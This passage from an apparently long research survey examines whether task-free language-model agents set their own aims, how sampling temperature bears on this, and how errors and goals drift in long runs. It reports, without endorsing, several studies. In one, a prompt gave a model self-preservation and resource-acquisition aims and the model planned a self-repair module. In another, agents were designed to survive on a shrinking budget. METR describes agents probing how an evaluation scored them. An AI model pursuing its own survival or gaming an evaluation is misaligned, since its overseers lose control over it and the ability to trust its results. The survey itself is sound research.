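No agent asked for more capabilities, complained about its limits or tried to continue past the end of the session. This is mildly reassuring, but the agents ran for only ten cycles, which left little time for such behaviour to appear, and their only tools for pursuing such goals were notes and messages.

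The agents also described feelings about their work, such as a "sense of accomplishment". To test how reliable these descriptions were, Szeider continued each finished run with each of the six models and asked the model to rate its own experience from 1 to 10. A model could therefore be answering after a history that another model had written. Grok 4's ratings averaged 1.0 after its own histories and 9.3 after Claude Sonnet 4's.

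In a later experiment, described in the lecture slides *What Do LLMs Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2026) gave four models an impossible task and a tool that supposedly restored their equilibrium but did nothing. After they used it, the aversiveness they reported fell by an average of 1.17 points on a seven-point scale. If a line of text can change such a report, an agent's statement that a project fascinates it is weak evidence that it has an aim, and its actions over several cycles are better evidence.

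### Other tools, other choices

Szeider's agents could do little except write, which may have encouraged them to philosophise. In an informal experiment reported in *Agents (or Humans) in Goal-Directed and Goalless Environments*, Ou (2026) gave agents a clean computer and told them to decide for themselves what to do. When an agent finished a goal, the program restarted it, and the agent chose its next goal by looking at what the previous round had left behind. This continued for 42 rounds.

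Ou started again several times on a fresh machine. Claude always built Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which cells on a grid live or die according to simple rules, though it sometimes changed programming language. Codex, from OpenAI, always built a to-do app. By the end, both agents' code was too disordered to maintain.

Ou points out that a computer with a terminal already suggests writing software, so the environment strongly influenced what the models chose to do. The experiment also used one version of each model and did not control temperature. Still, the results from repeated restarts are useful evidence that the project a model chooses unprompted can be as characteristic of it as the way it talks.

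Without further guidance, Claude kept adding unrelated features to the simulation. When Ou told it to spend about 80% of its effort consolidating existing work and 20% exploring, it moved on to more advanced kinds of cellular automata and to simulations in continuous space. The run looked much more purposeful, although the instruction didn't specify a subject.

Agents also chose practical projects in the AI Village, an experiment in which several models work alongside each other on computers. AI Digest's *Pursue whatever you'd like to* describes a free week in August 2025 when Claude Opus 4 played the number puzzle 2048 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed a newsletter of eight articles. The agents spent much of that week documenting supposed software bugs that were probably their own mistakes. In October, AI Digest (2025) told each agent to choose its own goal for a week, and the results included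 generative art and news digests.

Claude Opus 4 is closely related to the model that theorised about itself in all three of Szeider's runs. That model had a notebook, a person to talk to and a prompt about its own existence, so the runs are not enough to conclude that Opus models philosophise whenever they have no task.

Emergence is one subject that recurs across companies and tools. It came up in all three runs that Szeider describes in detail, through ants for o3, by name for Gemini, and through the Game of Life for Opus. Ou's Claude agents built the same game. Gemini's operator had used the word first, but the other cases suggest that models share an association between autonomous programs and complex systems, which they may well have learned from human writing about artificial life.

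### When the prompt asks for less

*Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026), the most comparable large test from that year, found much less purposeful behavior. It placed ten models in folders of realistic public-service records, such as a city's participatory budget or a hospital's staffing plan. The records contained unfinished business, including pending reviews and gaps in the data. The study used three open-ended prompts, as short as "Do what you want." Each run lasted up to 50 turns at a temperature of 0.7. Only the agent could change the folder, so no outside event could explain what it did.

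In 1,800 open-ended runs, 96.9% of agents read the records, but only 18.7% wrote anything or set themselves a task. In 80.3% of runs, the agent wrote no file and continued until it ran out of turns or time, though it was rarely inactive. Across the whole experiment, agents spent 27.3% of turns rereading files. Mistral Small, for instance, opened the introductory file on turn 1 and was reading it again on turn 50.

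The share of runs that produced something varied widely between models. It was 90.0% for Apertus 8B, 33.9% for Llama 3.1 8B and 32.2% for Claude Sonnet 4, but below 5% for six of the ten models. Agents with high rates had not necessarily found something worth doing. In about half of its runs, Apertus wrote only boilerplate, such as very short or generic files. A typical Llama run created four empty directories and wrote the same placeholder file three times.

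Claude Sonnet 4 took part in both studies and was more active in Szeider's, where it pursued subjects of its own for ten cycles in every run. In the other study, when given public-service records, it typically read each file once, wrote a single summary and stopped. In an almost empty folder, it produced something in only 10.7% of runs.

Several differences between the scaffolds could explain this. Szeider's prompt required the agent to choose something, the program required a plan in every cycle, and the agent had no way to finish. Kozachek and Srivastava let the agent end its run and required no plan. Most of their models were also smaller or older than Szeider's, which probably lowered the overall rate. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

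When Kozachek and Srivastava reworded the prompts without changing their meaning, some models' production rates changed considerably. Llama's ranged from 30% to 100%, depending on the wording and the set of records. The kind of output changed less. Llama's files never contained anything useful. Qwen2.5-7B wrote few files, but they agreed with the records.

Some agents that seemed idle were looking for someone to give them instructions. In 32.4% of open-ended runs, the agent wrote that it needed an instruction or clarification, compared with 1.2% of runs in the almost empty folder. It had no action for asking a person, so the run counted as inactive. When explicitly asked to summarise the files, agents produced something in 86.0% of runs. A vaguer request to look at the files and "see what needs doing" made little difference, with 19% of runs producing something, about the same as before.

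Training on assigned tasks may teach agents to go straight for a given target and make them worse at finding out what else they could do. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), agents explored three environments for 100 steps without task instructions. Qwen3-4B's exploration coverage fell from 28.5% to 18.8% after reinforcement learning on tasks.

An agent that keeps acting does not necessarily have a goal. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) describes a test in which researchers stopped agents partway through a task and replaced the task description with "xxxx". The earlier steps, the current observation and the list of possible actions stayed in the input. Agents could still carry on with ordinary actions because the history contained enough cues. A self-directed run could look purposeful for the same reason, since each step could follow plausibly from the last without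 the agent having a goal.

### Choosing tasks and keeping track of them

A scaffold can also require the agent to write down a task before it acts. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) did this with Qwen3-4B, a small open model. If the user supplied no task, the agent had to propose one, solve it by writing and running code, and save notes of its choosing to a file for later runs. The system prompt also included an instruction to be curious.

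The agent solved its own tasks well but chose them poorly. Over many runs it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a palindrome checker, a temperature converter and several programs that test for square numbers. Nachkov and colleagues attribute these choices to the training data, where such exercises are common. The training data probably also explains Ou's to-do app.

The agent sometimes proposed the same task again in the next run because it had failed to record that the task was complete, or had saved the answer without the question. Nachkov and colleagues got the most varied tasks when they encouraged the agent to store the task, the action and the outcome together. A user could also steer it towards something new, but the effect soon disappeared because the agent did not save the advice.

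The agent explored its folder only if the prompt encouraged it to, and then it often got stuck reading the same files. It could find and explain the program that controlled an agent, but when a question addressed it directly, it failed to connect that code with itself.

Before language models were good enough to act as agents, researchers had built software that sets its own goals. They call such systems autotelic, from the Greek words for self and goal. *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that is a simple learning program in a simulated kitchen. ChatGPT provides its goals through text.

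Each attempt, or episode, lasts 25 steps. In the mature stage of training, the program shows ChatGPT the previous episode and up to 60 goals the agent has already achieved. ChatGPT proposes a new goal and divides it into two to four of those goals. The agent replays the action sequences it has stored for them, with some random variation. ChatGPT then describes up to ten things the agent achieved, intended or not, and separately judges which goals the agent met. The program stores the successful sequences.

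In 10,000 episodes, the system accumulated about 9,000 distinct goal descriptions, such as "slice a yellow potato" and "cook two red ingredients". The complex goals that ChatGPT proposed were much less varied, and nearly all involved preparing some kind of meal. Colas and colleagues attribute this to the narrow environment. When they replaced eleven examples in the prompt with more abstract ones, the system discovered more varied and more abstract goals.

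Colas and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with human labels on 100 episodes and found that it missed 9% of successes and accepted 9% of failures. Accepting failures matters most when a goal is hard. If only one attempt in ten succeeds, the judge correctly accepts 9.1% of all attempts and wrongly accepts 8.1%, so nearly half of the reported successes are false. An agent that chooses its next goal based on these reported successes would then build on skills it never learned.

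An autotelic system is designed to generate its own goals, so it cannot show that a language model would start setting goals without being asked. It does provide a record of past goals and a separate check on whether the agent met them. Szeider's agents had to keep their own records and check their own results, and o3 could only predict that its algorithm would work.

### Prompts that supply the aim

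In *RSI-LLM*, Ishizaki fed the output of Llama 3 70B back to it, starting with a prompt that gave the model four aims: to preserve itself, protect its goals, improve its intelligence and acquire resources. The prompt also asked for tools to achieve each aim. The model planned a monitoring dashboard and a self-repair module, among other things, and began to write code. Ishizaki describes the model as pursuing the four aims, but it did not set any of them itself, and an ordinary tendency to follow instructions explains the result.

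*AGI Alignment Experiments*, an informal set of loops on GPT-3, shows the effect of naming an aim more clearly. Each loop had 20 iterations. In each, the program summarised everything so far, put a description of the AI's identity before the summary, and asked the model to continue its thoughts. One description listed three goals, including reducing suffering. Another gave the single goal of maximising humans' future freedom of action, and another read "I have no hard goals, I can do anything I wish."

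With three goals, the base model stayed on the subject, although its last output mostly repeated one sentence. The program reinserted the goals at every iteration, so this doesn't show that they lasted by themselves. With one goal, also reinserted each time, the text had turned into a book review by iteration 17.

When the prompt named no goals, the model's first output claimed that its programmers had assigned it to revive Usenet, an old internet discussion system. It was still writing about newsgroups at iteration 11, but it had no tools to pursue the goal. By iteration 17 it was repeating boasts about its vast intelligence, and at iteration 20 it criticised the whole text as a badly written story. It was still continuing a document, which had drifted from science fiction to a review of that fiction. There was only one run for each description, so the differences between runs could be accidental.

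In another informal test, someone fed the base version of Llama 3 8B its own output for about 20 iterations. From an empty prompt or a single token, it produced no structured text. After the line "You are a helpful assistant", it began to write in roles and state intentions, including "I will fire my entire staff." The test searched for words and phrases about plans and goals, so it measured goal-like language and did not show whether any intention carried over to the next iteration.

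*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026), the longest of these experiments, ran six agents for about twelve weeks and changed their prompt during the run. The agents had memory, internet access and a way to receive payments, and they used models from several companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The underlying software's default prompt described the agent as a personal assistant and included the line "You have no independent goals". At first, almost all of the agents' chat messages were replies to people or to each other.

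In late April, Masumori and colleagues removed that clause, along with the habit of staying silent when idle. They described the agent as "artificial life, living in the real world" and changed the labels "Assistant" and "User" to "Self" and "Other" in the transcripts it read. Spontaneous messages then rose steeply and came to dominate. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate emergent behavior from the effect of the new description. Their measure was also generous, since it counted a message as spontaneous if nobody had written in the previous 15 minutes.

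The agents were also designed to try to survive. Each had a budget that shrank with every call to the model, and running out counted as death. But nobody told the agents what to make. One composed more than a thousand pieces of music, and another collected its essays into a book, which a stranger bought for $5. These are among the clearest cases of agents setting their own goals and producing results outside an experiment, although some projects came from outside suggestions. For example, one agent made a game largely because a forum comment asked for one.

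No agent earned enough to cover its running costs, and after the initial $600 budget the researchers kept them going with $15 a day. They attribute the failure partly to the few ways software can earn money on the internet and partly to the agents themselves. In their experience, a model that solved assigned problems competently was much worse at finding the problems it needed to solve to keep running.

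## Whether self-set aims belong to the model, and whether temperature adds autonomy

To call an aim the model's own is to claim that the prompt did not name it, that it lasts beyond the cycle in which it appeared, and that it guides what the model does when something else favors a different action. An aim can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. Without being told to, Gemini 2.5 Pro planned to open its ninth cycle with a message about predictability, but the plan did not last until that cycle began. Ou's Claude agents kept extending the same simulation round after round, but their machine contained nothing else to work on, so continuing may have been the easiest next step.

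### Aims that grow out of other aims

Many of the aims an agent pursues without being told to are subgoals of the task in its prompt. An agent told to repair a program might look for a missing file, for example, only because the repair requires it. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), the evaluation group METR describes agents that tried to learn how an evaluation scored them. This was also a subgoal if it served their assigned task. One way to check is to withdraw the task, after which the agent should keep pursuing the aim only if it is independent of the task.

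On a strict reading, hardly any aim in the task-free runs is independent of instructions. Szeider's prompt told the agents to choose something to explore, and o3's work on ants was a response to that instruction. But perhaps no agent has aims that meet this standard. van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) argue in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* that every autonomous system starts with goals given to it by a programmer or, metaphorically, by nature. They say agents differ from other autonomous systems because they develop new goals while pursuing the given ones. For example, a capuchin monkey that learns to crack food open with a stone may start trying to crack open any object it finds.

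They also distinguish two meanings of autonomy, self-driven and authentic. A self-driven system keeps going without human help, like a robotic laboratory that plans its next experiment from the results of the last. An authentic system acts on what it has itself experienced and learned. Its choices depend on the history it can draw on, the actions available to it and its surroundings, and its actions change all three in turn.

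By this standard, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil judged that the language-model systems of the time were not yet agents. Coscientist, a GPT-4 system that ran chemistry experiments, had tools but kept no memory between experiments. The characters in Park and colleagues' 2023 simulated town did have memories, and some rearranged their day after being invited to a Valentine's party, but they could act only inside the simulation. A system that combined such memories with tools for acting outside a simulation would be a candidate for agency. The OpenLife agents, which have lasting memories and internet access, come closer to that combination than either earlier system.

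If an agent's history helps make a goal its own, the goal may belong to the model and its notes together. It could then belong to the agent without belonging to the model alone.

### Recurring choices and trained habits

Self-set aims recur across runs and differ between models, which is the main evidence that they come from the model. In Szeider's runs, GPT-5 always built projects and Claude Opus 4.1 always theorised about itself. Ou's agents returned to the same two programs after every restart. All the models in each study started from the same instructions, so the instructions alone cannot explain the differences between models.

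The rival explanation is that a model without a task does whatever its training made most likely. The calculators and palindrome checkers that Nachkov and colleagues collected are the clearest example. Szeider also thinks the patterns "likely reflect training data distributions and architectural biases", and suggests that GPT-5 and o3 invent a task when given none because training gave them a strong bias towards completing tasks.

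Both explanations predict recurrence, so recurrence can't show which one is right. A habit stored in the weights will appear in run after run and will differ between models that were trained differently. An aim that comes from training can still be the model's own, just as we usually consider people's interests their own even when they got them from their parents. The two explanations make different predictions about what happens when the model is given a task. A habit that appears only because the model has nothing else to do should disappear, whereas an aim should compete with the task.

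Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, come closest to testing this. They let models write about anything they wanted, then had a language model create 20 questions that would call for similar writing. They mixed these with 180 questions from Quora and offered 20 models pairs of questions from different categories. The model had to pick one question from each pair and answer it. Nearly every model picked the questions based on free writing more often than any other category, often by hundreds of points on Elo, the chess rating scale. A category with a 200-point lead over another would be picked about 76% of the time when the two are paired.

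So models choose this kind of writing even when they have other work available, which suggests that they don't do it only to fill a gap. But a language model wrote the questions in the winning category and people wrote the rest, and the same study found that models favour well-written questions, so some of the lead may come from the wording. All the models also saw the same 20 questions, so the result reflects a taste that models share and is little evidence of what any single model would pursue.

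Different models ranked question categories similarly, with a median correlation of about 0.79 between pairs of models, but for job-like tasks the correlation was only 0.5 to 0.6. Wang and colleagues call many of the preferences emergent, meaning that training objectives do not easily explain them. For example, developers often reward models for doing tedious work, but the models were more inclined to choose the shorter version of a task when it was tedious than when it was creative. However, training can also produce tendencies that nobody intended. Models from different companies have all learned from human writing, which contains plenty of complaints about dull work, and this would also explain why the models agree.

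### Why an end state may not be a preference

Small biases in each reply can carry a conversation between two copies of a model to a place that the model does not favour in any other sense, even though nobody else is steering. Two polite people who each want to give the other the last word can go on saying goodbye for minutes, even if neither enjoys farewells. Claude Mythos Preview's endless goodbyes look a lot like this.

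Claude Opus 4's choices in other tests also cast doubt on whether the blissful ending was a preference. When Anthropic let it choose between tasks, it favoured useful practical work, such as writing a guide to building a cheap water filter. If its conversations moved towards what it would choose, we would expect them to end in that sort of work. Claude also described the blissful state as joyful, but it would probably say the same of many other states if asked, so the description does not show that it was steering towards this one.

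Returning to a state after a disturbance also doesn't show that a model has an aim, since even a marble rolls back to the bottom of a bowl after a push. GPT-5.2 went back to designing systems by turn 22 although its prompt forbade it, but a bias in each reply could produce that return without any plan. A marble does not roll up and over the rim of its bowl to reach a deeper one, so a detour would be better evidence of an aim. In a detour, the model takes a step that it otherwise avoids in order to reach a later state.

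Even an explicit choice can reflect a local bias. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, several models strongly favoured one position in the pair, whatever the options were, and Wang and colleagues had to estimate and remove this bias before they could rank the options.

### Tests of ownership

Several changes to a run would together help separate what the weights contribute to an aim from what the prompt and the notes contribute, though no single change is decisive.

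| Change to the run | Expected if the aim lies in the model | Expected if it lies elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Change the opening | The same aim appears | The aim changes with the opening |
| Delete the notes | The model forms the aim again | The aim is gone |
| Swap the model, keep the notes | The new model drops the aim | The new model carries on |
| Offer a rival task | The model declines, or returns later | The model switches for good |
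| Attach a cost | The model pays up to some limit | The smallest cost ends the pursuit |

Researchers have changed the opening more often than anything else. In the tests by Ko and Geiping and by Kozachek and Srivastava, the models mostly kept their habits when the opening changed. Such comparisons need a baseline, though, because runs with the same opening also differ. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) had GPT-4o-mini extend its own text for 30 steps and grouped the endings into clusters by meaning. Two undisturbed runs from the same prompt ended in different clusters about 35% of the time. If a new opening led to a different ending in 45% of pairs, the opening would account for only about ten of those percentage points.

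Nobody seems to have deleted a task-free agent's notes to see whether its aim returns. Ou's restarts on a clean machine come close, since they removed all the earlier work and each agent picked its usual project again. Nachkov and colleagues saw something similar by accident when their agent failed to record a finished task and then proposed it again. In both cases, the same idea seems to have come from the weights again. This is evidence about where the idea comes from, but it doesn't show that the agent retained the aim in between.

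Kaplanski also measured how much a change of direction depends on the amount of history the loop keeps, by inserting a passage of text halfway through a run. When the program kept only the latest 12,000 characters, a 400-token passage moved about 36% of runs out of their original cluster and they were still outside it at the end. When it kept the whole history, the share was about half, and a 1,500-token passage raised it to between 75% and 80%. With the shorter history, the passage had usually dropped out of the context before the run ended. A new direction thus lasted better while the text that started it was still in the context, and an agent's written plan may work the same way.

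Szeider did swap models while keeping the history, but only to collect ratings of experience. Running the new models for another ten cycles would show whether GPT-5 continues a Claude agent's philosophy or starts building software. This experiment would need few resources and would probably be the most informative of the group, because it directly compares the influence of the weights with that of the history.

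The rival-task test has been run only on single choices. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, the models picked a task before starting any work, and the program cut off the job-like tasks after 300 tokens. A fuller test would interrupt a project the agent had chosen and see whether the agent came back to it. The rival task should appear among the agent's files rather than in a user's message, because a chat model that abandons its project when a user asks for something else is doing what post-training taught it to do.

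Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, attached costs and rewards to a model's favourite subjects. They gave each of several Claude models three open prompts, such as "Please feel free to talk about anything you want", 100 times each at a temperature of 1, and identified the recurring themes. The model then explored a virtual building with four rooms. One held messages about the model's themes, and the others held coding problems, repetitive chores and disparaging remarks. The model visited every room first, so it knew the alternatives, and then moved freely before the researchers introduced the costs and rewards.

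The models' stated preferences generally matched their behavior, though more closely in some models and conditions than in others. Tagliabue and Dung were studying welfare and remain uncertain whether they measured it. The main difficulty in using the study to judge whether a model's aims are its own is that the costs existed only inside the virtual environment. A model might save or spend its budget there because a character in such a story would.

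Extra work raises a similar problem, though it looks like a more natural burden to impose. Wang and colleagues offered models a choice between a task and the same task at double length. More capable reasoning models tended to choose the longer version of creative tasks more often. They may have been willing to do more work on something they favoured, or writing more may be no burden to them at all.

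### Why randomness does not amount to steering

A higher temperature can seem to make a run more autonomous, because its behaviour then appears to depend less on the prompt. Information theory gives a way to examine this. The entropy H of an outcome measures in bits how uncertain it is, and a fair coin toss has one bit. Over many runs with different openings,

H(aim) = I(aim; opening) + H(aim | opening).

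The first term on the right is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing the opening reduces uncertainty about the aim. The second is the uncertainty that remains.

Suppose half the runs open with a remark about insects and half with a remark about music, and the agent either simulates ants or composes a tune.

| What the agent does | H(aim) | I(aim; opening) | H(aim given opening) |
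|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the opening | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Follows the opening in 90% of runs | 1 bit | 0.53 bits | 0.47 bits |
| Picks either aim with even odds | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Always simulates ants | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding noise could change an agent from always following the opening to choosing between aims with even odds. The opening would then not predict the aim, but only because the sampler's random draws decide it. An agent that simulates ants whatever the opening says is equally independent of the prompt, yet its choice of aim has zero entropy, as it would if the model had a firm aim of its own. Independence from the opening is therefore not enough to distinguish a firm aim from a random choice. That requires observing what the agent does after the aim appears.

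The same formula works with the model in place of the opening. In Szeider's 18 runs, the three behaviour patterns have an entropy of 1.54 bits, and knowing the model reduces it by 0.97 bits. This figure overstates the model's influence because, with so few runs per model, randomly shuffling the patterns among the runs would still give an average reduction of 0.55 bits.

A higher temperature also does not reliably make the ending less dependent on how a run began. Kaplanski tried temperatures of 0.3, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.2 and trained a classifier to predict which of twelve clusters a run would end in. In dialogues between a curious character and a helpful one, its accuracy stayed between 57% and 61%. In loops that simply continued a text, it varied between 52% and 65% without falling steadily as temperature rose. Guessing would be right about 8% of the time. Kaplanski treats these small tests as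 exploratory. They also concern the meaning of the final text, which does not have to contain an aim.

### Aims in nearly deterministic runs

Szeider's agents ran at temperatures between 0 and 0.2, and in every run they found something to pursue. At T = 0.2, a token that is half as likely as the top token at T = 1 becomes only 1/32 as likely, so chance only decides between tokens with nearly equal probabilities. If randomness were the source of self-set aims, they should be rare at these temperatures.

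The temperature of zero recorded for GPT-5 may have had no effect, since *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the later GPT-5.6 Sol has no temperature setting. The Claude agents, which ran at 0.2, also chose their own subjects, so the argument can rely on them instead. Their choices show that aims can appear without much sampling noise, but not whether more noise would have produced more or different aims.

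### Temperature and new ideas

The belief that temperature adds something like initiative resembles an older belief that it controls creativity. In *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024) tested the older belief by giving a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model the prompt "Write a story." They generated 100 stories at each of seven temperatures from 0.001 to 2 and compared them with the story produced by greedy decoding. Stories at high temperatures did not reach much further in meaning from the greedy story than those at lower temperatures. Raising the temperature mainly reduced the number of samples needed to find something unusual.

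Thirty-six people then rated 31 of the stories on five-point scales. Each additional unit of temperature raised the rating for novelty by about 0.31 points and the rating for difficulty of following the story by about 0.24. Ratings for typicality and cohesion did not change significantly. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 would therefore add about 0.6 points for novelty and about half a point for difficulty. The experiment used one prompt and one model that is now old, and the program sampled only from the 50 likeliest tokens, which limits the effect of a high temperature.

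Later work mostly agrees. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) scored the diversity of GPT-4o's product ideas at 0.618 at T = 0 and 0.679 at T = 1, against 0.773 for ideas from people. The increase closed about two-fifths of the gap to the human score, but above T = 1 the output often became nonsensical. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity*, raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 increased the number of categories among 990 ideas from 22 to 23, and at 2.0 the text was often too garbled to classify. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) found no visible relation between temperature and its measure of convergent creativity.

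*DORA Explorer* (2026) gives a reason for this. Temperature acts on single tokens, and a sequence of less likely tokens can still lead to the same action. An agent might write "build a to-do list", "create a task tracker" and "make an app for chores" on three high-temperature runs and produce much the same program each time.

### Noise as a way out of a rut

It is still reasonable to think that randomness helps. An agent that rereads the same file fifty times may never find anything to pursue, and one unlikely token could send it to a different file. If it found a project there and kept to it, the randomness would have contributed to the aim without directing what the agent did afterwards. Nor would the accidental beginning make the aim less authentic. People find careers by accident, and on van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's account a goal becomes authentic through the agent's own history, which can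 include accidents.

Agents with assigned tasks sometimes benefit from some randomness. In *OPT-BENCH* (2026), GPT-4o repeatedly revised its solutions to hard combinatorial problems. Its rate of faulty solutions fell from 0.28 at temperature 0 to 0.18 at temperature 0.2, apparently because greedy decoding sometimes got stuck on one invalid structure. Its results got worse at temperature 0.8. On machine-learning tasks, where feedback showed which way to adjust, it did best at temperature 0.

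The helpful range was much higher in *Learning from Trials and Errors* (2026), which tested a system that plans physical actions. It succeeded 52.6% of the time at T = 0, did best between 1.25 and 1.5, and fell to 47.0% at 2.0. The system proposes several actions, and a separate reflection step picks one. A high temperature makes the proposals more varied and the reflection step filters out the bad ones, so the benefit comes from combining randomness with selection. A task-free agent is given no standard for selecting, so it would already need some preference to benefit from randomness in the same way.

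Noise might matter most at the start of a run. Farid's repetition loops become harder to leave with time. If plans do too, a chance idea in the first cycle could turn into a lasting project as the agent keeps rereading its notes about it, while the same amount of noise fifty cycles later would change nothing. Nobody has measured whether plans become harder to leave with time.

### The missing experiment

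No published study appears to have varied the temperature of task-free agents while keeping everything else fixed. Szeider used 0 to 0.2, Kozachek and Srivastava 0.7, and Wang and colleagues 1.0 for their "free time" sessions, but the models, prompts and tools also differed, so readers can learn almost nothing about the effect of temperature by comparing the studies.

The experiment would probably need a model with public weights, so that the researcher can set the temperature. It would use several opening prompts that neither name a subject nor require the agent to choose one, and repeat each one to measure how much identical runs differ. It should also use a truncation rule such as top-nσ, which admits the same tokens at every temperature. Otherwise the agent might lose its aims at higher temperatures only because its text had become incoherent.

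For each temperature, the researcher would record how many agents adopt an aim, how much the aims depend on the opening, and how many agents still pursue them after losing their notes or finding a rival task. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30% in the share of agents with a lasting aim, the researcher would need about 290 runs at each temperature, or about 1,450 runs for five temperatures. This is feasible, because Roush and colleagues ran 4,200 attempts in one part of their work on coding agents.

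A further variation would test whether noise helps agents find aims that they then keep. Some agents would run at a high temperature until they had written down an aim and at a low temperature afterwards, while others would run at a low temperature throughout. If noise helps, the first group should end with more lasting aims. If both groups end with equally many, the early randomness has at most changed which aims the agents chose.

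## How aims and accuracy drift in long runs

An agent can keep its aim but carry it out badly, or it can gradually turn to a different aim. Researchers have measured both, but almost always in agents with human-assigned goals. Those agents also kept receiving new information, such as prices, emails or the next question, so their runs were open loops.

### How small errors add up

If every step of a task succeeds with probability p, and the steps are independent, then all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of steps right completes 100 steps without a mistake about 37% of the time, and 500 steps less than 1% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the number of steps H at which the success rate falls to s:

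H = ln s / ln p.

The number of steps H that a model can complete with an even chance of success is about 69 at 99% accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9%. Two models with these accuracies would score almost the same on a test of single steps, yet one could complete tasks with ten times as many steps.

The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the agent never repairs a mistake. Repairs change the result a great deal. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of going off track at each step and, once off track, a 10% chance of recovering at each step. In the long run it is on track 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01), or 91%, of the time, even though it will almost certainly have made mistakes. Coding agents can often recover because a failed test reveals the error. In a closed loop, the model has to find the error by rereading its own text, which may be what misled it.

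### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Accuracy doesn't stay constant either. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received one word and had to look up that word's number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge.

Almost all of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested, which had 4 to 32 billion parameters, were nearly perfect on the first turn when answering without reasoning first. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would produce the same failure rate, but the model's accuracy started higher and fell as the run went on. Changing the temperature did not affect the trend.

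The decline could come from the growing context or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model updated the previous total properly, even when that total was wrong.

Accuracy was somewhat lower at turn 100 than at the start even with a fully correct history, which shows an effect of length. It fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Larger models showed less of the length effect but no less self-conditioning. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, which have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history but still got worse after one with errors.

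Self-conditioning resembles the copying that produces repetition loops. A model trained to predict likely text will tend to continue a list of wrong sums with another wrong sum.

Qwen3 models showed no self-conditioning when they reasoned before each answer. At turn 100, they were as accurate after a history of only wrong answers as after a history of only correct ones. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to produce correct results instead of likely continuations, or it may help that the program deletes their earlier reasoning, so they work out each turn afresh. For models that don't reason first, deleting older history also reduced self-conditioning, but asking them to check their own answers did not fully eliminate it.

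Reasoning also lets a model do far more steps in one reply. When Sinha and colleagues asked for many additions at once, DeepSeek-V3 could do no more than six without writing out its working, while GPT-5 did 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy. By the compounding formula, that would require an error rate of at most about one in 10,000 steps. But a reasoning model can correct mistakes before it answers, so its error rate on individual steps may be higher.

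The running total is an unusually forgiving task because the model needs only one number from its last answer. In a longer project, a mistake may affect many files and decisions, and starting each turn afresh would not undo those effects. But Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests, including household tasks and online shopping.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that a counter the model wrote down and read back at every step remained reliable where a running total had failed, because the model only had to add one. However, inserting blocks of text into the context damaged the counter far more than it damaged the work within each step. After an interruption, an agent might therefore still do each step well but have the wrong count of completed steps.

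### Whether a model needs its own replies

If a model's mistakes make later mistakes more likely, it might do better if it couldn't see its earlier replies. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tested this on real conversations between people and chatbots. They had four models, from Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2, answer each message twice, once with the full conversation and once with a reduced version. They then had GPT-5 compare the two answers for quality and for staying on topic.

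| What the model received | Result compared with the full conversation |
|---|---|
| All user messages, with each reply cut to one sentence | Often better |
| Only the latest exchange | Often about as good |
| All user messages and no replies | Slightly lower quality, equally on topic |
| Only the current message | Much worse |

The one-sentence summaries did best of the reduced versions and led to answers about a quarter shorter. When the context included a model's full earlier replies, the model tended to repeat them instead of addressing the new request.

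The model also carried over details that no longer applied. In one conversation, a user asked for code that groups data with UMAP and later asked for a different method, t-SNE. When its earlier reply was in the context, the model kept a distance measure from the UMAP code, which introduced a bug. Without that reply, it wrote correct code. Huang and colleagues call this context pollution.

In most of these tests, the earlier replies came from the original chat logs, so the model being tested had usually not written them. When Huang and colleagues used each model's own replies instead, leaving them out often worked about as well as keeping them.

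More than a third of the users' messages made sense by themselves, and those that didn't often depended only on what the user had said before. A closed loop has no user to restate the request, so if its program removed the model's own words, only the opening prompt would remain, and any aim the model had set itself would be lost. These results therefore don't show that a closed loop can discard most of its past.

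### Drift from an assigned goal

An agent can also end up pursuing the wrong goal without making any errors. *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) studied this by putting language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, and *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) moved it to software development. The researchers assigned the goal in all three studies.

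| Study | Assigned goal | Competing pressure | Length of run | How they scored drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
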